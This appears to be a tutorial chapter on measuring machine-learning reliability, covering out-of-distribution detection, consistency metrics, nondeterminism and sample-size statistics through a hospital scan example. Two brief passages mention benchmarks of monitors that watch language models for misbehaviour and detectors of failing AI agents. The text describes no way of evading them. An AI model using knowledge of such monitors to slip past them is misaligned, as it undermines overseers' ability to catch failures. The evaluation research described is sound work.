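The pooled accuracy is a respectable 88.6% even though the classifier does no better on children than a coin toss. It is also a poor predictor of accuracy when the mix of scans changes. If B opened a children's ward and the mix became 500, 150 and 350 scans, the pooled accuracy would fall to 73.9%, even if the network and its accuracy on each region stayed the same.

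With only fifty scans, the margin of error on the 44% is about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the network has a problem with children's scans, but not how large the problem is. B should therefore choose the number of scans for each region separately, since a random sample of the whole hospital will contain few from the rare regions. It should also count missed pneumonias separately from false alarms, because a network that output "clear" for every scan could have high accuracy and still miss every case.

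### Language models with undisclosed training data

B can ask A which scans the network learned from, but developers of large language models often do not disclose their training data, so a tester can't check directly whether a question is unfamiliar. Testers have several substitutes, but none guarantees that a question is unfamiliar.

One way to choose unfamiliar inputs is to ask about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training data end. The answers were not available during training, but a model may still guess them from earlier patterns. For example, if the same party has won a seat for fifty years, a model can name that party as the winner of the latest election without knowing the result. Developers can also blur the cutoff by training a model further on later material or connecting it to a search engine. When the answer can't be guessed, the best reply is "I don't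 know", so the test measures whether the model declines appropriately and not how accurate it is.

Invented entities have the same limitation. If a tester makes up the name of a medicine and asks for the usual dose, any dose is wrong. A model may avoid giving one because the name looks odd, but still make up a dose for a real but obscure medicine. The tester could instead supply a page of invented facts about the medicine and ask questions that the page answers. The tester would then have correct answers to score against, but the test would measure reading rather than what the model does when it lacks the information.

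Testers can generate new problems with known correct answers. For example, a program can fill a timetable puzzle with random numbers and calculate the solution. The model cannot have memorised that exact puzzle, but it may have been trained on thousands of the same form, in which case only the numbers are new. Changing the form makes the problem less familiar, but testers then have to check that it still has one right answer and has not simply become harder. Published problems may also end up in the next model's training data.

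It helps to specify which training data an input is unfamiliar relative to. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests monitors, which are programs that watch language models for misbehaviour, on types of misbehaviour absent from the monitors' training examples. It acknowledges that these tests are still familiar relative to the data on which the underlying models were first trained.

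### Scores for recognising unfamiliar inputs

No list of regions will be complete, so many systems also calculate a score for each new input and flag it as unfamiliar if the score is too low.

The simplest score is the network's confidence, the *maximum softmax probability*. Its weakness is that softmax uses only the differences between raw scores. If one scan has raw scores of 5 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "clear", and another has 1 and −3, the difference is 4 for both. Both therefore have a confidence of 0.982, even though the second scan produced a much weaker response overall.

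In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that keeps this information. For raw scores f₁ to f_K, the negative energy is

−E = log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K).

The negative energy is 5.018 for the first scan and 1.018 for the second, so a threshold of 3 would separate them. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's confidence was almost the same for a CIFAR-10 photo (1.0) and a photo of a house number (0.99), but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

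They compared the two scores on six unfamiliar datasets, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence threshold let through 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy threshold 33%. The AUROC for distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on photos of textures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also finds that the best way to combine the raw scores differs from one network to another.

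Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training examples. But the usual training loss depends only on differences between raw scores, so it does not force their overall level to be higher on familiar inputs. The energy score also does not avoid the overconfidence of ReLU networks, because their highest raw score can keep growing as inputs move further from the training data.

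Another approach uses the features in the network's last layer before the raw scores. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how much each feature normally varies. Suppose pneumonia scans average 4 on one feature and 1 on another, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the features vary independently. A new scan with features of 6 and 3 is two units above both averages, which is 1 standard deviation on the first feature and 4 on the second, so its squared distance is 1² + 4² = 17. The second feature contributes most of this because it varies less among pneumonia scans. The detector repeats the calculation for "clear", takes the smaller distance, and flags the scan if that distance is too large. A nearest-neighbour detector is similar but measures the distance to stored training examples instead of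 class averages.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually have no unfamiliar inputs when they set the threshold, so they use familiar ones. Suppose hospital A sets aside 1,000 of its scans that were not used in training, sorts them by score, and puts the threshold just above the 50th-lowest score. About 5% of familiar scans will then cause false alarms.

Next month, A takes 1,900 scans on its usual scanner and 100 on a borrowed portable machine. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds. The numbers of false alarms are calculated from the share of familiar scans accepted, but the numbers of portable-machine scans caught are invented.

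| Familiar scans accepted | False alarms (of 1,900) | Portable scans caught (of 100) | Portable scans missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 | 30 | 70 | 61% |
| 95% | 95 | 60 | 40 | 39% |
| 90% | 190 | 75 | 25 | 28% |

A higher threshold catches more of the portable scans but also stops more ordinary ones. At the middle setting, most flags are false alarms because ordinary scans are much more common. A knew the 5% in advance but could not have predicted the 40 misses, since these depend on how the portable machine changes the scores.

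Misses are often more common than in this example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photos. Scores based on the networks' outputs missed over 60% of unfamiliar photos on average. For a language network trained on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset used for the 100 copies of BERT, the scores missed more than 92% of the examples from each of two other text datasets.

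B can also apply A's threshold to its 10,000 scans as a group. If they resembled A's scans, about 500 would score below it. If 3,800 do, the distribution has clearly changed, even though B cannot tell which individual flags are false alarms. A count near 500 would be less informative, because the haze from B's scanner might not affect the score.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can waste good outputs by flagging inputs that the network handles correctly, and it can miss errors on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

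They also point out that the point at which inputs count as "unfamiliar" is a matter of choice. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos correctly. As they made the photos brighter in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Each output is either right or wrong, but nothing in the photos determines at which step they become unfamiliar.

Suppose a perfect detector flags all of 1,000 photos at the middle brightness step and none of 1,000 ordinary photos. Based on these figures, the network would make 448 errors on the brightened photos and 63 on the ordinary ones. Discarding the flagged outputs would remove 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, but also 552 correct outputs.

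Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs on 27 unfamiliar datasets, using two network designs for each. Nine of the datasets contained only new classes. In most of those cases, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. It discarded no correct outputs, because the network has no correct output for a new class. On altered images, including adversarial ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and discarded many correct outputs.

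The 7% depends on the mix of inputs, and the result could be much worse in use. Suppose 5% of inputs belong to new classes and the network is wrong on 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 inputs, the network makes 50 errors on new classes and 95 on familiar ones, so a perfect detector of new classes would miss 66% of the errors.

The same study compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the criterion. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but had no such advantage at recognising unfamiliar images. Building a simple version of this monitor without the training images that the network misclassified raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Guérin and colleagues chose the best threshold in hindsight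 for the monitors that need one, so those monitors will probably do somewhat worse in use.

Later studies also found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not reliably identify wrong outputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 image networks. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, but only 0.63 for separating correct from wrong outputs on familiar images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a detector flagged most of one set of radar images as outliers, although the networks classified them accurately. It flagged fewer images in another set, on which the networks were less accurate.

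### What the scores measure instead

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means only that the network's output is split between familiar classes, and a large feature distance means only that the input's features are unusual.

In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The network did not need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell its three classes apart, so the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. If haze from B's scanner produces features similar to those of fluid, the features of B's scans could overlap with those of A's pneumonia scans in the same way.

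Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photos contain several objects but have only one label. When Li and colleagues used output scores to tell such photos from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

To estimate how much a better distance measure could help, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones for training. With features from the largest network they tested, even this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult dataset. They treat this shortfall as irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features.

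Common remedies have costs or limits of their own:

- **Training on outliers.** Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain on a set of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images dropped by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "other" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but struggled with hamsters and mice.
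- **Comparing several networks.** Disagreement among networks reflects uncertainty about which familiar class to choose. More familiar training data reduces this uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs do not disappear. In their experiment with an approximate version of this method, detection became worse as the training set grew.

The first result matters most to B, which would rather have a classifier that works on scans from its scanner than one that flags them all. Li and colleagues make the same point about images from different hospitals and advise developers to decide which kind of classifier they want.

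### Limits of learning from familiar data alone

Some of these failures are unavoidable for any detector trained only on familiar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar training data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule. It must do so for every case in a chosen family, whatever the share of unfamiliar inputs in use.

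They prove that this is impossible, under fairly general conditions, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, suppose each input is a single number, with familiar inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 3. Inputs between 1 and 2 could be either. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, accepting everything up to 2 gives an error rate of α/2, while accepting only inputs below 1 gives (1 − α)/2. Accepting the overlap is therefore better when α is 0.1, with an error rate of 0.05 rather than 0.45, but worse when α is 0.9. The training data are identical in both cases because they contain only familiar inputs, so no algorithm can choose the better rule both times.

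Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues show that detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn to handle all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee for unlimited training data is of little practical use.

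The results are more favourable when a clear gap separates the two kinds of input. Fang and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, detection is then learnable and a nearest-neighbour method works. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of training examples needed vary from case to case without a common limit. Even by that definition, a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. B can therefore expect a detector to do better on a photo of a cat than on a scan with a faint haze from a new scanner.

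### Detection without error labels

Guérin and colleagues can judge monitors by the errors they catch because their test images have labels. B has no labels for its 10,000 scans, but it can calculate a score for each scan on the first day. If a scan shows a condition outside the two classes, correctly flagging it always catches an error too.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also complement monitors trained on known failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* reports that adding such detectors helped language-model monitors catch types of misbehaviour missing from their training. A small monitor with a detector did better than one 20 times larger without it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies this kind of detection to AI agents that fail without an error message. Its detector compares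 each step of a run with steps from successful runs and scores the run by its most unusual step. This requires no examples of failure, but somebody still has to know which runs succeeded.

B can use the flags to decide which scans to label first, however it later handles flagged cases. Suppose radiologists label 100 random scans from the 3,800 flagged ones and 100 from the other 6,200, and find 30 errors in the first group and 8 in the second. That suggests about 1,140 errors among the flagged scans and 496 among the rest, so the detector would catch roughly 70% of the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring this share, and the 200 labels would give B a first, rough estimate of it. If B labelled only flagged scans, it could not estimate how many errors the detector misses.

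## Measuring consistency

To measure consistency on its 10,000 unlabelled scans, hospital B must first decide what to change between outputs, because each change tests something different.

### What to vary

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different output reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Network, input and settings | Randomness in how the system runs |
| The training seed | Training data, procedure and input | The training data did not settle the output |
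| A small detail of the input | Network and right answer | The output depends on something irrelevant |
| The wording of a question | Model and meaning | The output depends on phrasing |
| The hardware or the server's load | Network, input and settings | Rounding differences can tip the output |

Some of these changes are useless for some systems. B's classifier does the same arithmetic every time it processes a scan, so repeated runs on one machine would normally give identical outputs, even for scans it gets wrong. The five retrained copies are far more informative. Users of a commercial language model can't retrain it, but the model usually picks its words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers.

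Small changes to the input can test the consistency of both kinds of system, as long as the right answer stays the same. B could make each scan 1% brighter or shift it by two pixels. Cropping the lower edge would be a poor test, because it might remove the part of the lung that contains the fluid, and then the output should change.

Rewording a question carries the same risk. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used a language model to write alternative formulations of each test question, and other models to remove those that meant something different. The researchers kept questions with at least five valid formulations. For each tested model, they called a question *reliable* if the model was right on every formulation, *brittle* if it was right on some, and *absent* if it was right on none. Accuracy alone can't separate these groups, because a model with 60% accuracy might be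 reliable on 60% of the questions or brittle on all of them.

Human annotators agreed with the judges' decisions on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs of formulations. Even a low error rate can matter, because one formulation that changes the meaning is enough to make a question look brittle. If 2% of the accepted formulations did this, about 15% of questions with eight formulations would contain at least one.

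### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the system chooses among them, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. Even at temperature zero, the same question often gets different answers in practice, though it should always get the same one.

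Part of the reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00, and the same thing happens when it adds the other 0.004, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds up to 1.01.

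In a post quoted on Willison's software blog (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation between runs to server load. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the chip groups its additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The company rejects a common theory that the variation arises because a chip's many processing units finish their work in an unpredictable order. According to the post, running a language model usually involves no additions whose order depends on which unit finishes first.

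A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But a long answer contains many tokens, and once one of them differs, the model continues from a different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells a code-editing model, repeats a figure from Thinking Machines Lab of 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs. The 80 outputs differed in their text, but many may have meant the same thing.

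Engineers can remove this variation by using *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% in the original post from Thinking Machines Lab. SGLang also lets users fix the random seed of each request, so that answers repeat even at temperatures above zero.

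Fixed outputs help with audits and debugging, but they make repeated runs useless for measuring how settled a model's answer is. Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 51% and "clear" 49%. On a deterministic server at temperature zero, it will answer "pneumonia" every time, although the two probabilities are nearly equal. A tester who wants to detect this should leave the randomness on or change the wording of the prompt.

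### When two answers count as the same

Two outputs of B's classifier are the same if they name the same class. For free text, the tester has to decide which differences matter. Suppose a language model describes one scan as "pneumonia in the left lung", "left-sided pneumonia" and "pneumonia" on three runs. The first two descriptions are equivalent. The third leaves out the side, which doesn't affect whether B should call the patient back but matters to a doctor comparing the scan with next month's. The tester should write down the rule before looking at the outputs, because otherwise they could easily adjust it until the system looks consistent.

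The best way to compare answers depends on their type. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* uses a program that detects equivalent mathematical expressions, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. The paper's method also extracts the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, checks the structure of software commands, and uses several language models to judge answers to open questions.

A judge model needs an explicit rule for which differences between answers to ignore. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what language models know about the languages that children learn to read, tells its judge to ignore only capitalisation, spacing, and hyphens at the beginning or end of an answer. This rule suits questions that ask for an exact form, such as the plural of a word. It would not suit the scan descriptions, because it would treat "pneumonia in the left lung" and "left-sided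 pneumonia" as different answers.

Testers also need to compare the judge with people. *ListQA* (2026) does this for questions whose answer is a list. Human graders and a judge model marked the same 3,313 list items from 571 responses by three models. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each response, which combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of right items that the response lists. The human and judge scores had a correlation of 0.965, so a judge like this is good for ranking responses. However, the judge was slightly stricter on average for all three models. It gave Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 0.346, compared with 0.374 from the human graders.

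Near-equivalence causes a further problem when testers sort answers into groups, as they do when they calculate entropy over meanings. Suppose a tester treats two doses as the same if they differ by less than 10%. Then 5.0 mg matches 5.4 mg, and 5.4 mg matches 5.8 mg, but 5.0 mg doesn't match 5.8 mg. So the number of groups depends on which answer the tester starts with. Counting how many pairs of answers match avoids this problem because it doesn't require groups.

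Comparing answers with each other can give a very different result from comparing each answer with the label. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, no two matched, so the disagreement rate was 100%. But a tester who recorded only success or failure would see three failures and call the model perfectly consistent.

### Disagreement rate, pass^k and outcome consistency

The *disagreement rate* between two copies is the number of inputs on which their outputs differ, divided by the total number of inputs. With more than two copies, a tester can average this rate over all pairs. B's five copies form ten pairs. Suppose they are unanimous on 8,200 of the 10,000 scans, split four to one on 1,200, and split three to two on 600 (these numbers are illustrative). A four-to-one split means that 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and a three-to-two split means that 6 do. The average disagreement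 rate is

(1,200 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.6) / 10,000 = 8.4%.

B could also report that not all the copies agreed on 18% of scans. That percentage tends to grow as B adds copies, because each new copy may disagree with the others. The average over pairs doesn't tend to grow this way, so it is better for comparing studies that used different numbers of copies.

Whether 8.4% is low depends on how common each output is. If every copy output "pneumonia" for a random 10% of scans, two copies would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance and subtracting the result from 1. If B's copies output "pneumonia" for 10% of scans, kappa is 1 − 8.4/18 = 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from chance. B should also run the copies on scans from A that were not used in training.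 If they disagree on only 3% of those scans, the increase to 8.4% suggests that A's training data determine fewer of the outputs on B's scans.

Many tests of language models record only whether each run succeeded. Let p be a model's success rate on a task. If the runs are independent, the probability that k runs all succeed is p^k. The average of this probability over all tasks is called *pass^k*. In contrast, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a single task.

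A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose a system succeeds in four out of five runs. Using 0.8 for p gives 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for pass^4, but this overestimates pass^4 on average. An unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of four runs that contain only successes. Five runs contain five groups of four, and only one leaves out the failed run, so the estimate is 1/5 = 0.2.

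Rabanser and colleagues define *outcome consistency* as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 for a task that the system always solves or never solves, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time. At p = 0.8 it is 0.6² = 0.36. The formula is closely related to disagreement. Two independent runs have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 minus twice that probability. (An earlier preprint of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation, which the published version corrects.)

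Consider two systems that both have 50% accuracy.

| | Always solves the same half of the tasks | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| pass^4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| pass@4 | 0.5 | 0.9375 |

The consistent system is easier to work with when nobody checks the results, because users can learn which tasks to give it. The inconsistent one could be more useful when the results are easy to check. For example, if a program can test whether code works, letting the inconsistent system make four attempts at each task will produce working code for about 94% of the tasks.

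A system that fails every task every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, although its pass^4 is 0. High outcome consistency is therefore no evidence that a system works, and improving a system can lower its outcome consistency. If a system goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

### Counting right and wrong outputs separately

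To avoid rewarding repeated mistakes, testers can report consistency separately for right and wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues' *correct-consistency* measures consistency on right outputs for retrained copies by counting only inputs that both copies get right. The illustrative table below applies it to two pairs of copies, each tested on 1,000 labelled scans.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
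| Both copies right | 840 | 700 |
| Only one copy right | 90 | 90 |
| Both copies wrong | 70 | 210 |
| Consistency | 91% | 91% |
| Correct-consistency | 84% | 70% |

Both pairs have the same consistency, but the second pair repeats three times as many errors.

B can also measure how often one copy repeats another's errors. Suppose the 90 disagreements in the first pair are evenly divided, so each copy is right on 885 scans and wrong on 115. Each copy is then right on 840/885 = 95% of the scans the other gets right, and makes the same error on 70/115 = 61% of the scans the other gets wrong. If B planned to use the second copy to check the first, the 61% would matter most, because the check would miss that share of the first copy's errors.

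When there are more than two possible answers, two copies can give different wrong answers. These cases need their own row because the copies disagree. Counting them as repeated errors would make the system look more consistently wrong than it is.

### Repeated runs of AI agents

AI agents complete tasks in many steps, so two runs can differ in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. They left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in them.

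Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any variation would come from causes such as server load. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so those models ran on their default settings. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

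The study has twelve metrics: four for consistency, three for robustness, three for predictability and two for safety. Of the consistency metrics, one compares outcomes from run to run, one measures how much the cost, time and other resources vary, and two compare the agent's actions. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the refund policy and pays the refund, but on another run checks the policy first. One action metric compares how often each type of action occurs, and gives these two runs a perfect score of 1. The other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here two of the three actions must be replaced, so the score is 1/3. The tested agents likewise chose similar types of action on each run but varied the order.

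Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many were sensitive to rewording of their instructions.

The robustness metrics can miss some of this sensitivity. The metric for rewording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that solved only the first 50 of 100 tasks in their original wording, and only the other 50 after rewording, would get a perfect score even though every outcome had changed. Comparing outcomes task by task would reveal these changes.

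Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They think the more structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other explanations. They leave safety out of the average because averaging could hide a few catastrophic actions among many harmless ones.

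The gap between accuracy and outcome consistency must eventually narrow as accuracy rises, because an agent that solves nearly everything must have the same outcome nearly every time. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.81 at 95%. The finding is still relevant to today's agents, which fail often enough to be very inconsistent.

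In the same study, removing the 24 tasks with errors in the answer key raised accuracy and improved calibration but did not reliably improve consistency. This is expected from the formula for outcome consistency. If the key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer on every run will fail every time and get a perfect consistency score.

### Humanity's First Exam

Language models can give inconsistent answers even to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

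The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the variations change things like the wording, objects or layout. The strict score, family pass^4, requires a model to be right consistently, both on repeated runs and across the related prompts. The lenient score, family pass@4, gives a model credit for succeeding in at least some of its attempts.

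| | Top five models |
|---|---|
| pass@1 (accuracy on a single run) | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The difference between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. The leading models evidently can answer these questions but don't always do so. About 73% of the wrong answers came from tasks that depend on visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on those tasks than on text.

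Faisal identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model. It failed on 7.6% of families, but its share of wrong answers is much lower, because a single error can cause a whole family to fail. Faisal's statement that it "fails nearly 8% of the time" is therefore misleading.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also makes models look less consistent than they would on typical easy questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. If each model had a 3% chance of error on a question, the chance of at least one error in the 20 answers would be 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would be only 2%. The exam therefore contains many more error-prone questions than a random sample of easy questions would. However, the five models date from before the final test, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam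 and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the following months.

The exam shows that a model can answer 97% of easy questions correctly and still be noticeably inconsistent. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because counting mugs and reading signs are common tasks, even if the pictures are new. A model could be perfectly consistent on this exam and still be inconsistent, or consistently wrong, on scans from a new machine.

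### How many runs are enough

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a system will always succeed on a task. If the true success rate is 55%, five runs will all succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as low as 55%. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all successful | Lowest success rate compatible with the result |
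|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The same calculation applies to retrained copies. If all five of B's copies output "pneumonia" for a scan that B chose in advance, up to 45% of further copies might still output "clear". Across the 8,200 unanimous scans, the average share of further copies that disagree would be much lower, because nearly every copy would agree on most of them.

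When the success rate is near 50%, a tester needs about 100 runs to estimate it to within 10 percentage points and about 400 to estimate it to within 5. That would be expensive for every task in a benchmark, but a tester who only wants an average over many tasks can use fewer runs of each. The standard error of the average, which is roughly its typical error, is

√((B + W/K) / T),

where T is the number of tasks and K the number of runs per task. B is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same task. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of the ones that matter.

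Of the two systems with 50% accuracy, the one that always solves the same half of the tasks has B = 0.25 and W = 0, while the one that solves every task half the time has B = 0 and W = 0.25. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 5 percentage points for both systems. Four runs of each task reduce it to 2.5 points for the inconsistent system but leave it at 5 for the consistent one, because its results are the same in every run. Only adding tasks would reduce the consistent system's standard error. With just the 26 tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept from τ-bench, it would be nearly 10 points however many times they ran the system.

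Large numbers of runs can therefore give a false impression of precision. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks for AI agents, with five different programs connecting the models to their tools and three levels of reasoning. It used 53,100 runs, about three of each task for every combination. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, and the three leading models were within 1.1 percentage points of each other. If the difference between two models' success rates varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average difference over 100 tasks would be at least 2 points. A gap of 1.1 points would then not show which model is better at everyday tasks in general.

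Estimates of outcome consistency are also biased upward when there are few runs. A system that solves every task half the time has a true outcome consistency of 0. But in five runs it can't succeed exactly half the time, and it will sometimes succeed in all five or in none, so its score will average 0.2. If C is the score from K runs, the corrected score is (K × C − 1)/(K − 1), which here averages (5 × 0.2 − 1)/4 = 0. Without this correction, studies with fewer runs will tend to report higher consistency for the same system.

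The timing of the runs also matters. A thousand runs on a quiet night may all have similar batch sizes, so they won't show how answers vary on a busy morning. Testers who want to know how a language model behaves in daily use should spread the runs over different times and days.

With 10,000 scans, B can estimate the disagreement rate between two particular copies with a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points. The larger limitation is that B has just five copies, and another five seeds might produce noticeably more or less disagreement on its scanner. To find out, B would have to ask A to train more copies, since running the same five again would reproduce the same outputs.

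## Estimating how often the system is wrong on unfamiliar inputs

Hospital B knows that its five copies disagree on 8.4% of its scans, but patients are affected by the installed copy's errors. B can directly estimate how often that copy is wrong by labelling a random sample of scans. Other methods use only unlabelled scans, and most of them depend on an assumption that B can't check without labels.

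### Labelling a random sample

Suppose radiologists label 300 random scans from the 10,000 and find that the installed copy is wrong on 48 of them, or 16%. (Like all of B's numbers, these are illustrative.) If errors on different scans are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of an error rate p estimated from n scans is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.16 × 0.84/300) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true error rate is probably between 12% and 20%.

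The formula doesn't work if the radiologists find no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. B can then use the same calculation as for repeated runs that all succeed. If the error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, B could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Even a few errors would raise this upper limit considerably.

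| Errors in 300 cases | Highest error rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A classifier has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would classify all 300 scans correctly only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need an error rate of about 0.035%.

In the rule, n is the number of independent cases in which the error could have happened. If 30 of the 300 patients have pneumonia and the classifier detects all 30, the upper limit on the share of pneumonias it misses is about 3/30 = 10%, not 1%. If the 300 scans come from only 60 patients, they may contain little more information than 60 scans, which would raise the upper limit on the overall error rate to about 5%.

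The rule also assumes that B chose the classifier before the test. Suppose B tests five classifiers, each with a true error rate of 1%, and installs any that makes no errors. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

### Very low error rates and changing conditions

To show that the error rate is below one in a million, B would need 3 million labelled scans without an error. At 100 scans a day, collecting them would take 82 years. Systems that must almost never fail would need even longer tests. To show that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

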